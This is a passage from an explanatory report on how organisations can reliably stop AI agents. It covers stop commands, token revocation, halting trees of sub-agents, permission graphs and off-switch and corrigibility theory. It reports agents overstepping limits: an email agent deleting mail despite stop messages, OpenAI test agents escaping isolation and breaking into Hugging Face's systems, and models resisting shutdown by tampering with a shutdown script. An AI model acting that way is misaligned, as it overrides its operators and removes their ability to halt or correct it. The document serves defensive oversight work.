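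OpenClaw did have a stop command. Tom's Hardware cites other users who say a plain "stop" is hard-coded, which would mean the harness acts on it whatever the model does. Yue's longer messages presumably went to the model as ordinary conversation. According to OpenClaw's release notes (2026), test version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The notes do not mention Yue, but two of her three messages match. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "stop deleting my email" might not have worked even after the update, and someone watching their inbox empty is unlikely to remember the accepted wording.

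It is unclear how much she lost. The agent wrote afterwards that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, but an agent's account of its own actions is poor evidence, as the Replit case showed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. The agent also wrote the approval rule into its permanent memory file. That should protect the rule from compaction, but the model still has to enforce it.

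### Triggers and measures of supervision

A change in what an agent may do automatically should trigger a review of its stop controls if a person who could have refused an action no longer sees it beforehand, or if the person who would have to halt the agent has less time to respond or takes longer to do so.

| Change | When to review the stop control |
|---|---|
| Removing approval from actions that write, delete, pay, send, publish or change access | Always |
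| Blanket approval for commands or scripts whose contents can vary | Always |
| Replacing a person's approval with a classifier, or changing the classifier's model or rules | Always |
| First operation at night, at weekends or on a schedule | Always |
| Much larger volumes of data, where approval depends on an instruction to the agent | Always, until software enforces the approval |
| Longer permitted runs | When they exceed the longest run in the reviewed configuration |
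| More agents or requests per supervisor, including after staff changes | When time per request falls below the level at the last review |
| Removing approval from reading non-sensitive files in a closed workspace | Not normally, but record the change |

After any of these changes except the last, the organisation should measure its supervision again. The override rate is the share of requests or runs in which a person refuses, corrects or interrupts the agent. It is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread. Suppose a supervisor refuses 3 of 300 requests, or 1%. The organisation then stops requiring approval for 270 harmless ones, and she refuses the same 3 of the remaining 30. Her override rate has risen to 10%, although she has caught nothing new. Comparing the same types of action before and after the change avoids this error.

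A falling override rate can mean that the agent has improved or that the supervisor is paying less attention. Planting a few requests that the supervisor should refuse can help to distinguish the two, provided the harness discards any that she approves. If she caught nine of ten planted requests before the change and catches five now, her attention has slipped.

The organisation should measure response time from when the first warning becomes visible to when someone gives the order to stop, and should test it during the hours when the agent runs. Yue noticed quickly and decided at once, but she had to run to another machine to act on her decision. For an overnight agent, the test should start with the on-call person asleep at home, and they should use only the phone or laptop they would have with them. If the response takes 40 minutes and the organisation can tolerate only ten, it should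 restore approval for consequential actions at night or run the agent during the day.

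## Credentials, scheduled jobs and sub-agents that keep running after a stop

Summer Yue stopped her agent by killing every process on one computer. That was enough, presumably because the agent had not started anything elsewhere. An agent with wider permissions can leave work on many machines, including machines owned by other organisations. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can outlast an agent's own process, including remote subtasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs, delegated credentials, reservations and operations that an outside provider has already begun. A stop has to reach all of these, so the operator needs to be able to find them.

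### One stop, step by step

Suppose an online furniture shop has an agent that sets prices, orders stock and arranges deliveries. At 10:05 on a Monday the manager notices that it is ordering far too many chairs, and an administrator tells the harness to stop.

A stop first has to halt whatever is already in progress. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a race between the stop and running tools, retries, open approval requests and sub-agents. If the harness checks for a stop only once per step, it can still start a tool after the administrator has issued the stop. Checking before every tool call and every request to the model prevents this. The harness also has to withdraw open approval requests, or a colleague who clicks "approve" after the stop could still place an order.

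Some agent frameworks do not reliably stop actions. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports tests of the stop and timeout functions in six frameworks. LangGraph.js acknowledged a cancellation, but the cancelled action took effect afterwards. In CrewAI, the timeout error appeared only once the action had finished. According to *Airlock* (2026), which compares the controls that frameworks offer, CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and on the number of steps.

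By 10:06 the agent's process has ended. The administrator looks for what remains and finds seven things:

- An access token that the agent obtained at 10:00 is valid until 11:00, and other programs hold copies of it.
- The chair supplier has accepted 12 orders and will ship them in the afternoon.
- A job on a company server will change prices at 2 a.m. It runs under the server's own account, so revoking the agent's credentials will not affect it.
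- The stock system contains a rule, which the agent wrote, that orders more chairs whenever fewer than 50 remain.
- The shop's website runs a discount script that the agent deployed last week.
- Five sub-agents are comparing suppliers, and each has started four more.
- A delivery company's agent is booking vans at the shop's request.

She should first disable whatever can create more work, because if she cancels the 12 orders first, the stock rule or a sub-agent could place new ones. She should then clear the queue, and finally remove the scheduled job, which is not due until 2 a.m. Zhu and Wang's procedure follows a similar order. It first blocks new permissions under the withdrawn authorisation, then has each receiving service refuse actions that rely on that authorisation, and accounts for any work already on its way.

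Zhu and Wang tested parts of this procedure in a small simulation. In two runs they only cancelled the task, and in a third they only blocked new permissions. In all three, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through. When the receiving service also rejected actions under the old authorisation, the scheduled action failed, even after a restart. They designed these few runs to show the problem and used no real service providers, so the results don't show how common it is. The results suggest that the service that would carry out the action should be where it is blocked.

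The usual signs that a stop succeeded can all be accurate while the agent's earlier actions continue to take effect. In one of the paper's examples, the operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token and sees that the process has ended, but a message already in a queue can still turn a reservation into a purchase. The paper's procedure therefore has three verdicts: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. An indeterminate verdict never changes to stopped just because time has passed. For example, if a shop has not heard from its delivery company by noon, it should record its van bookings as indeterminate and keep calling.

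### Tokens that outlive a disabled agent

Many services control access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a person or organisation without having their password. The program presents an access token with each request. When that token expires, the program uses a longer-lived refresh token to get another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies how to revoke both. It requires services to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If a service can't revoke access tokens, revoking the refresh token leaves the current access token working until it expires.

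How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how the receiving service checks tokens. Some services check with the issuer every time a token is used, so a revoked token fails at its next use. Others check the token locally, using the permissions and expiry time it contains. If a shop's agent gets a one-hour token at 10:00 and is disabled at 10:05, it can't get new tokens, but a service that checks locally will accept the existing one until 11:00 unless the organisation has built another way to notify it.

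Those 55 minutes matter only if a running program holds a copy of the token, as the shop's sub-agents do. If they could spend $4,000 a minute, like the payment agent in an earlier example, they could spend $220,000 before the token expired. A reviewer should assume the token has a full hour left, because the agent may have renewed it just before the stop.

Shorter lifetimes reduce this exposure but require more frequent renewal. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) gives five minutes as an example, which would mean 288 renewals a day for each continuously used token instead of 24. Five minutes would still be far too long for the payment agent that had to stop within 22.5 seconds. The paper favours an online check at each use, which slows every transaction but allows revocation at short notice. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*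 (2025) proposes limiting the number of operations instead of relying on time alone. A credential that covers 20 payments of up to $200 limits the loss to $4,000, however late it is revoked.

Okta, whose software manages logins and access for many companies, sells a kill switch for agents. Okta (2026) said in March that the switch could "instantly revoke all access tokens" and deactivate an agent's access across the whole organisation. But according to an Okta support page, an administrator has to disable three items by hand: the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server, which issues the tokens. After that the agent cannot get new tokens, but existing ones stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

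The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, since the tokens can be revoked, but revoking them is a fourth step that someone who had read only the announcement could easily miss. The support page also says that suspicious behaviour does not activate the kill switch, and advises customers who need a quick response to set up alerts and keep written instructions. Those instructions should specify who may disable the authorisation server, because doing so would presumably cut off new tokens for any other agents that use it.

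Even an explicit revocation can fail to reach the systems that enforce it. Large organisations often place gateways between agents and tools, and each gateway allows or refuses calls according to its own copy of the permissions. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed revocations on to four gateways. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 later calls still took effect. The result was the same in every run.

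The share was about half because the researchers had cut off half the gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment shows that a revocation can be acknowledged even when part of the system does not enforce it at all. The researchers repeated the experiment with an agent that could react to each result. With some gateways cut off, the agent made 145 changes after the revocation. When the revocation reached every gateway, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the affected systems finds no new changes during a set period. An organisation should find out whether "revoked" on its dashboard means that both conditions have been met or only that someone sent the revocation message.

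If the shop's agent shares credentials with its accounting software, the administrator can't cut off one without the other. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* quotes Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket, who recommends a separate key for each agent so that a company can see which one is running up charges. Separate keys also let the company revoke one agent's access without disturbing the rest.

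Access can also come through a credential that nobody associates with the agent. Revoking everything PocketOS had issued to its coding agent would not have disabled the Railway token that the agent found in an unrelated file. Another source quoted by IT Brew, Will Pocknell of the technology firm Insight, warns about settings that make one platform trust another. An agent that logs in through Microsoft's Entra may have access to Google Cloud because of a setting that the administrator has to remove on Google's side.

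### Stopping a tree of agents

The shop's agent started five sub-agents, and each of those started four more, so the administrator has to halt 26 agents, including the original. If each of the 20 at the lowest level had also started four, there would be 106.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, proposes three controls for sub-agents that outlive the agent that started them. The first is recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop signal passes it on to the agents it started. This is fast and needs only one order, but every link between an agent and one it started has to work. With 26 agents there are 25 links, and if each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 22% of stops will leave at least one agent running. A failure near the top leaves more agents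 running, because every agent below it misses the signal. If the administrator kills the first agent's process before it has passed the signal on, none of the others receives it.

The platform can therefore do this work more safely than the agents can. *xChk* (2026) describes an identity system that keeps its own record of each agent's parent. When an agent is deleted, the system uses this record to revoke the agents below it and their keys. This reaches orphaned agents if the record includes them, but revoking a key does not recall requests that other services have already accepted. Surapani and colleagues point out that sub-agents may have independent credentials, so the record can also be incomplete.

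The second control is a time limit, after which a sub-agent shuts down automatically. This works when the stop signal is lost, because an orphan with a 30-minute limit will end within 30 minutes even if nobody knows it exists. The orphan can still do harm in that time, and a short limit interrupts long tasks. An agent that may start others could also get around the limit by starting a replacement just before its own time runs out. The platform can prevent this by counting the time from the start of the original task.

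Reid and colleagues also recommend caps on how many sub-agents may run at once, how often they may call other services and how much computing power they may use. A cap limits how much can keep running if a stop fails, though it doesn't stop anything already running. With a cap of ten, the shop would never have had 26 agents to halt. But the platform can count only its own agents, so an agent with an account at a second cloud provider could start more there.

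"Tree" is a simplification, because two agents may use the same sub-agent. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent and customer service agent share a translation agent. Halting everything below the purchasing agent would disrupt customer service, but sparing the translation agent could let purchasing work continue through it. *VERA* (2026) sets out the rule that an agent stays active if it has another valid authorisation and loses its access when it has none. Zhu and Wang add that the shared agent should switch explicitly to the other authorisation, so that it can finish translations for customers but not for suppliers. In an emergency, an organisation without such software may have to halt the shared agent anyway.

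None of the three controls works on another organisation's agent unless that organisation cooperates. *Airlock* notes that A2A, a protocol through which agents can hand tasks to one another, lets an operator cancel tasks one at a time but has no command to cancel them all. A2A also does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. Under MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver may ignore a cancellation. These rules are reasonable, because a supplier that has already loaded a lorry cannot undo that by deleting a task. But they mean that the shop has only requested a stop at the delivery company, and the agent there may still be running.

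Changes to the shop's own permissions may also come too late for work that crosses this boundary. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a multi-day negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent confirm its authority immediately before it commits, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. On the open internet, where no shared marketplace sets the rules, they see no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid.

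### The inventory of things to stop

At 10:06 the furniture shop's administrator needed a list of everything the agent had started, similar to the record Lu recommends. The list should show, for each entry, where it runs, which credential it uses, who can end it, how long that takes and how to confirm that it has ended. Software should add the entry when the agent creates the job, key or sub-agent, since nobody will keep track of 26 agents by hand.

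A review also has to look for anything the list has missed. Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services company, told IT Brew that he recommends auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it. There is no time for this audit in an emergency, so the organisation should do it at the review. The audit may need to cover more than 60 days, because a job that runs once a quarter can leave no trace in that period. A stop drill, described in a later section, can reveal further gaps.

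Each change in the following table should trigger a review, because it can put activity beyond the reach of a stop that worked before.

| Change | What the review must add to the inventory |
|---|---|
| Right to create accounts or keys | Every account and key the agent creates, and who can delete them |
| Right to schedule work or write automatic rules | Each job and rule, the system that runs it and the account it runs under |
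| Right to start other agents | Each sub-agent's parent, location, credentials and time limit, and the cap on their number |
| Right to deploy code | Each deployed version, where it runs and how to withdraw it |
| Right to delegate outside the organisation | The tasks handed over, a contact who can cancel them at any hour the agent runs, and the point after which cancellation is impossible |
| Longer-lived credentials | The new expiry time and the steps for revoking them early |
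| Shared credentials | Every other program that uses them, and a replacement credential for each |
| New service outside central revocation | The separate steps for cutting off access there, and who has the rights to carry them out |

A review is needed when an agent gains a new right, not each time it uses that right. Once the right to start sub-agents has been reviewed, a sixth sub-agent needs only an entry in the inventory, as long as it stays within the cap and has no new permissions of its own.

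An agent can gain some of these rights without anyone granting them. If a server runs every script in a certain folder each night, an agent with write access to that folder can schedule work. So reviewers should ask what other systems do with the files and records that the agent can change.

The slowest entry in the inventory determines how long the halt takes. Suppose central revocation cuts off nine services within a minute, but someone has to log in to the tenth by hand, which takes 20 minutes. In the earlier payment service example, detecting the problem and deciding to stop took 14 minutes. If the tenth service is that payment service, stop time rises from 15 minutes to 34, and the threshold for a maximum loss of $10,000 falls from about $667 a minute to about $294.

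## Permissions that reach the stop control itself

An inventory of what an agent has started is only useful if the agent cannot change it. Suppose the furniture shop keeps this inventory in its stock database, where the agent has write access. While tidying old records, the agent could delete the entry for the 2 a.m. price job. After a stop, the administrator would work through the remaining entries and believe she had finished, even though the price job could still run.

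Permissions that reach the stop control break the fourth condition for a working stop, which is that the agent must not be able to alter or disable the means of stopping it. Besides the switch, those means include monitoring to notice a problem, approval settings to hold back risky actions, logs to find what is still running, and access rules to keep a revoked agent out.

### Ability and disposition

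Whether an agent interferes with its stop control depends on what its permissions allow and what the model tends to do. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, with an imagined agent called Robot. People can always shut MuZero down, whatever its goals, because it has no way to prevent them. Robot knows that people could shut it down, and it can disable its own off-switch, so whether it shuts down depends partly on its goals.

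| | The model tends to accept a stop | The model tends to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions do not reach the stop control** | The stop works | The stop works, although the agent may look for other ways to continue |
| **Permissions reach the stop control** | The stop works until a mistake, a planted instruction or a model update interferes | The stop may fail when someone needs it |

An agent can break its stop control without any tendency to resist being stopped, so an organisation may need a review even if its stop has worked every time. If asked to free disk space, the agent might delete the logs that an administrator would need after a stop. If asked to repair a failed update, it might restore an old configuration that lacks the latest approval rules. A planted instruction could cause similar damage.

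The model's disposition can also change while its permissions stay the same, as when the organisation switches to a newer model that inherits all its predecessor's permissions. Testing gives only limited reassurance, since a model that accepts a stop in all of 100 independent tests could still refuse about 3% of the time.

The organisation can control an agent's ability more easily than its disposition. It can usually remove a permission within minutes, whereas disposition comes largely from training by the model's developer. Removing the ability also works on a badly behaved model, as long as the organisation knows everything the agent can reach.

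Even an AI developer can find that hard to know. Perez recounts a July 2026 test of hacking skills in which OpenAI meant to keep some 1,200 agents isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, reached the open internet and tried to evade the automated scorer. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for this test, so the agents' conduct is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary deployments. But the isolation was supposed to hold whatever the agents tried. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

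### The off-switch game

Theorists have mostly assumed that an agent can interfere with its off-switch and asked when it would have a reason to do so.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot with one possible action. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person in charge, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either permit it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is unsure of *U*, the action's value to her. Switching off has a value of 0.

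A rational person who knows *U* permits the action when it would benefit her and switches the robot off when it would harm her. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of its best alternative:

> Incentive to wait = the smaller of E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0) and E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0)

The first expression is the probability of a good outcome times its average benefit, which the robot would give up by switching itself off. The second is the probability of a bad outcome times its average harm, which the robot would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to bypass a rational person. If it assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, it has a positive reason to wait.

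Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7 because the person blocks the action in the bad case. The incentive to wait is the difference, 7 − 1 = 6.

The result changes if the person makes mistakes. If she judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 13*q* − 6. This is better than acting at once only if she is right more than about 54% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, she has to be right more than about 90% of the time. A confident agent therefore has less reason to defer to a fallible person. Sometimes this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

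The game also assumes that waiting does not reduce the payoff. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the game's main results depend on this assumption. In the original example, if waiting until the morning reduced the payoff by more than 6, the robot would do better to act during the night.

Garber and colleagues also show that an agent can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person when each of them has information that the other lacks. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the agent knows which system the deletion code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

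| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **New system** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

The best average result is 1 point if the agent always waits for permission, but the average is 1.75 if it runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code. A tool that gives an agent private information can therefore reduce its reason to wait, even if the tool can't change anything. But taking information away isn't a reliable remedy, because Garber and colleagues also found cases where an agent with less information deferred less.

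### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' efforts to correct it. It lets them alter it or turn it off and does not deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' control when it creates other agents.

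They then try to write a goal for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should do its job until someone presses the button, then shut down. It should not try to prevent or cause the press, and it should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

Rewarding the agent for its work while the button is unpressed, and for shutting down once someone presses it, can give it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Suppose the work is worth 100, shutting down is worth 40, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent expects 70 on average, so it would gain by preventing the press if doing so reduced its reward by less than 30. If shutting down were worth 160, it would gain by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving. Setting both values to 100 makes the agent indifferent to the press, so it also has no reason to repair a broken button.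 Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

Thornley shows that the difficulty affects a wider class of agents. His shutdown problem is to design an agent that meets the same requirements, except the one about building other agents. He proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press.

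Such preferences are hard to avoid in a useful agent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If its preferences are complete and consistent, it must prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In most cases it therefore has a reason to influence how long it runs.

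Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares what people want may then prefer to stop. One of Thornley's conditions requires the agent to be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, and Thorstad thinks an agent that respects people's wishes would not meet it. Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough.

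Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody could shut it down. None of this theory tells a deployer which permissions are safe to grant, because in each model the agent can already interfere with the switch, while the deployer is deciding whether to give it that ability. The models also assume an agent with well-defined preferences, which a language model may not have.

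Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' most relevant finding for deployers is that maintaining a given incentive to wait reduces an agent's usefulness more when the agent has more actions to choose from. This suggests that a good disposition becomes harder to design as permissions grow, but it does not identify which permissions are dangerous.

The switch in these models is also a single, clearly labelled object. In a real system, the action that disables it may look like a routine edit to a settings file. Forcing a system to obey the switch is also not enough. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a system that is programmed to obey a shutdown instruction. If it has learned the wrong goal, it may still avoid situations where it could receive one, even for a trivial gain.

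### When the agent can change the shutdown mechanism

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when they have access to the shutdown mechanism. According to Thorstad, who calls this the most comprehensive assessment so far, thirteen models received a list of maths problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, a message warned each model that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The script was in the model's working environment, so the model could interfere with it. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

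OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable models in the study, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added a prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt made clear that the models should allow shutdown even if it interrupted their task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

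Thorstad thinks unclear instructions explain much of this. The researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown served any purpose beyond interrupting it. Researchers at Google DeepMind later gave three leading models exact instructions for shutting themselves down, which were to keep fetching problems, and the models stopped resisting. They also stopped when the researchers explained that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. This is hard to reconcile with self-preservation, because a model protecting itself should have resisted more after hearing that.

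So the experiment is weak evidence that models try to survive. It is better evidence that a stop is unreliable when the agent can change it, since under either explanation the shutdown failed because the model had that access. Ambiguous instructions are also normal in an emergency, and Summer Yue's "do not do that" was no clearer than the researchers' first message. A control outside the models' environment could have ended every run, however the instructions were worded.

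The rates should not be applied to other agents, because they come from one harmless task and from models that their developers have since replaced. In *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), newer models' non-compliance with stop requests varied by model and setting, and some models continued even after confirming that a request was genuine.

### Effective permissions as a graph

An agent can often change more than its own permissions directly allow, because other programs act on what it writes. Suppose the furniture shop's agent may edit a configuration file that lists delivery areas. Every ten minutes, a deployment service reads the file and applies whatever settings it contains, using administrator rights. The service also accepts a setting that controls whether the agent's orders need approval, so the agent could turn off approval by editing the file.

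Each grant looked harmless to the person who made it. The agent could edit the file but was not allowed to apply settings. The service could apply any setting, but when the shop installed the service, only trusted staff could edit the file. Together, the two grants let the agent remove its own approval requirement by adding one line to the file.

A reviewer can see such combinations by drawing a graph with a point for the agent and for each file, program, account and setting. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first can change the second or cause it to act. The agent's effective permissions are everything it can reach by following arrows. In the shop, arrows run from the agent to the file, from the file to the deployment service, and from the service to the approval setting.

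The reviewer can find these paths as follows:

1. List everything the agent can write to or call directly.
2. For each item, find which programs or people act on it, and with what rights.
3. Add everything that those programs or people can change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears, then look for parts of the stop control in the list.

A single new permission can add many items to this list. If 30 servers run the scripts in a shared folder like the one in the previous section, write access to that folder lets the agent change all 30 servers.

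Surapani and colleagues explain why ordinary permission checks can miss such paths. They distinguish a graph of authority, which records who gave which rights to whom, from a graph of information, which records where content comes from and where it can go. In a well-designed system, authority can only shrink as one party delegates it to the next, so a check of the authority graph would show that the shop's agent has fewer rights than its manager. But the information graph would show that the agent's text also reaches a service with more rights than either of them. Security researchers call such a service a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

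Some paths pass through the agent's own memory. After the inbox deletion, Yue's OpenClaw agent wrote the approval rule into its permanent memory file, and an agent that can add a rule to a file can usually delete it too. Paths can also pass through people. If an administrator routinely accepts the agent's suggested configuration changes without reading them, the reviewer should draw an arrow through that administrator, even though the changes formally require human approval.

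The graph can overstate what an agent can do. For example, the deployment service might reject any change to approval settings from the delivery file, which would block the path. A reviewer should test this before removing the arrow. The graph can also miss things the agent can do, because it contains only known connections. Nobody at PocketOS would have drawn an arrow from the coding agent to the production database, because nobody expected the agent to find the Railway token.

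An agent's path to a stop control is usually best blocked close to the control. The shop could move the approval setting to a separate file that only two administrators can edit. The agent could then keep its access to delivery areas, and a new path to the old file would no longer let it change the setting.

### Growth that nobody requested

Many organisations review an agent when someone requests a change to it, but its effective permissions can also grow without a request.

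An agent can gain control over its own stop controls through group membership. Suppose the shop's agent belongs to an "operations" group because it needs access to the delivery calendar. Six months later, a new employee in that group needs to edit monitoring alerts, and the administrator grants the right to the whole group. The agent can now switch off the alerts meant to detect its mistakes. The change record lists only the group and the employee. Giving the agent its own account, with no group membership and all rights granted directly, prevents this but takes more work to maintain.

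Tools from other companies can also change. A calendar connector that could only read appointments might gain a function for creating automatic rules. If the organisation has approved every function on the supplier's server, the agent receives the new one as soon as the supplier adds it. The organisation can avoid this by approving only named functions and fixed versions. The supplier could still change what an existing function does on its own servers, so the organisation also needs a contract that requires advance notice of such changes. Surapani and colleagues cite research by Bühler and colleagues showing that tool servers frequently run with broad access to the computer that hosts them. An update to such a server may therefore use this existing access without anyone granting a new permission.

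Exceptions accumulate too. An engineer gives the agent temporary access to a log folder to diagnose a fault, and nobody removes it. If staff add two exceptions a month and remove one, the agent has 12 extra permissions after a year, each with its own arrows. Permanent approvals like those CodeBuddy offers build up the same way. Every exception should have an expiry date that software enforces, since people rarely remember to withdraw access that causes no visible trouble.

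IMDA added advice on change management to its framework in May 2026 to prevent small changes from having outsized effects, particularly in complex systems. When an agent's access grows without anyone requesting it, the organisation must detect the change before it can manage it. Each night, software can recalculate what the agent can reach, compare the result with the reviewed configuration and report any difference. This check could miss access that someone grants and withdraws within a day, so changes to the stop control's own settings should raise an alert immediately.

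### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025) is a simpler rule about combinations. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

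The rule is designed for attacks through planted instructions. An attacker who wants to steal customer records through an agent's inbox needs the agent to read the attacker's email, open the records and send them out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack. A product team can apply the rule in minutes without drawing a graph. The rule also shows that whether a permission is dangerous can depend on which other permissions the agent has.

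The rule gives much less protection to a stop control. An agent that reads only trusted files can be allowed to access and change sensitive systems and still comply with the rule. If those systems include its own approval settings, the agent can disable them by mistake. The agent in the PocketOS deletion would probably have complied too, because nothing in Crane's account suggests that it was following planted instructions.

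The properties are also broad. "Can change things" applies equally to an agent that saves drafts and one that can edit its own spending limit, so moving from the first to the second would not change the count. The rule also covers only one session, so an agent could read a malicious email, save a note about it, and act on the note in a later session with different access. Many useful agents need all three properties, so their safety often depends on the approver's attention. The rule is a reasonable minimum for defence against planted instructions, but an organisation that follows it still has to check for paths to the stop control.

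### Triggers without a threshold

Earlier triggers used thresholds, such as the amount at risk per minute. Those calculations rely on a measured stop time. If the agent can change its stop control, the measurement no longer sets an upper limit, because a stop that took 15 minutes in the last test might not work at all. Even an agent that can spend only $10 a minute should therefore have a review if it gains a path to any of the following:

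| What the agent could change | How this could defeat the stop |
|---|---|
| Its own access policy or group membership | It could regain access that someone had revoked |
| Approval settings, or the file that holds an approval rule | Actions could go ahead before anyone sees them |
| Monitoring rules and alerts | Nobody might notice the problem |
| Logs or the inventory of running work | The stop could miss whatever the records omit |
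| Budget, rate or time limits | The loss could keep growing while people respond |
| The mechanism that restarts the agent | It could start again after someone has halted it |

A path counts however many steps the agent would need to take. A path that existed at the last review but was discovered later also counts, because the earlier approval didn't account for it. Rights to create credentials, covered in the previous section, belong in the table if a new credential could give access to any of these systems.

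Some agents need limited access to these parts. An agent usually has to add entries to its own log but rarely needs to edit or delete them, and many logging systems can enforce that difference. The reviewer should check what happens when the log is full, because an agent that writes thousands of lines an hour could push out the entries someone needs. The reviewer should also check read access, because an agent that can read the alert rules could keep its payments just below the amount that raises an alarm, perhaps following a planted instruction.

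The restart mechanism can undo a stop even if the agent never touches it. Many servers automatically restart programs that end unexpectedly, so the agent may be running again a few seconds after an administrator kills its process. The stop procedure has to disable the restart first, from an account the agent cannot use.

Separation is hardest for agents that manage computer systems, because their job may be to change access rules, alerts and restarts. Such an agent can keep these rights over other systems if its own stop control runs under accounts and on machines it does not manage. If it administers all the company's servers, this may mean paying another provider to host the stop control and a copy of the logs. A company that doesn't want that expense should exclude at least one server from the agent's control and run the stop control from there.

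## Connections that make stopping harmful or incomplete

Even if an agent cannot interfere with its stop control, people may hesitate to use the control when stopping the agent would harm something else. The fifth condition for a working stop is that stopping is safe. Whether it is safe depends largely on what other systems expect from the agent. A harmless stop can become dangerous when another team starts relying on the agent's output, even if nobody has changed the agent.

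### Coupling and complexity

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified technologies by their coupling and complexity. Tight coupling means that a change or halt in one part quickly affects others. Complexity, in Perrow's sense, means that parts interact in ways that operators did not plan and often cannot see. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since one cancelled lecture rarely affects another department. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however careful their operators are.

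Perrow also argued that people close to a problem in a complex system need freedom to investigate it, but that tight coupling leaves no time for this and requires orders decided in advance. This dilemma applies to stop controls because someone who sees an agent misbehaving may have to halt it before knowing what depends on it, or let it continue while they find out.

Perrow's categories rest on judgement, and other researchers have cited air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled operation with very few serious accidents. Perez classifies agentic AI as complex and tightly coupled too, and concludes that the law should treat its failures as normal. This classification is too general for a single deployment, because an agent that drafts reports for one person is neither complex nor tightly coupled.

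An organisation can also make other systems depend more closely on the agent without changing the agent's permissions. Suppose the furniture shop's website copies the agent's prices once a night. If someone halts the agent at noon, customers notice nothing that day. If the website instead requests a price from the agent whenever a customer opens a page, the same halt leaves the shop without prices within seconds.

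### Four kinds of stop

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, using an escalator, a process plant, a railway and agentic AI as examples.

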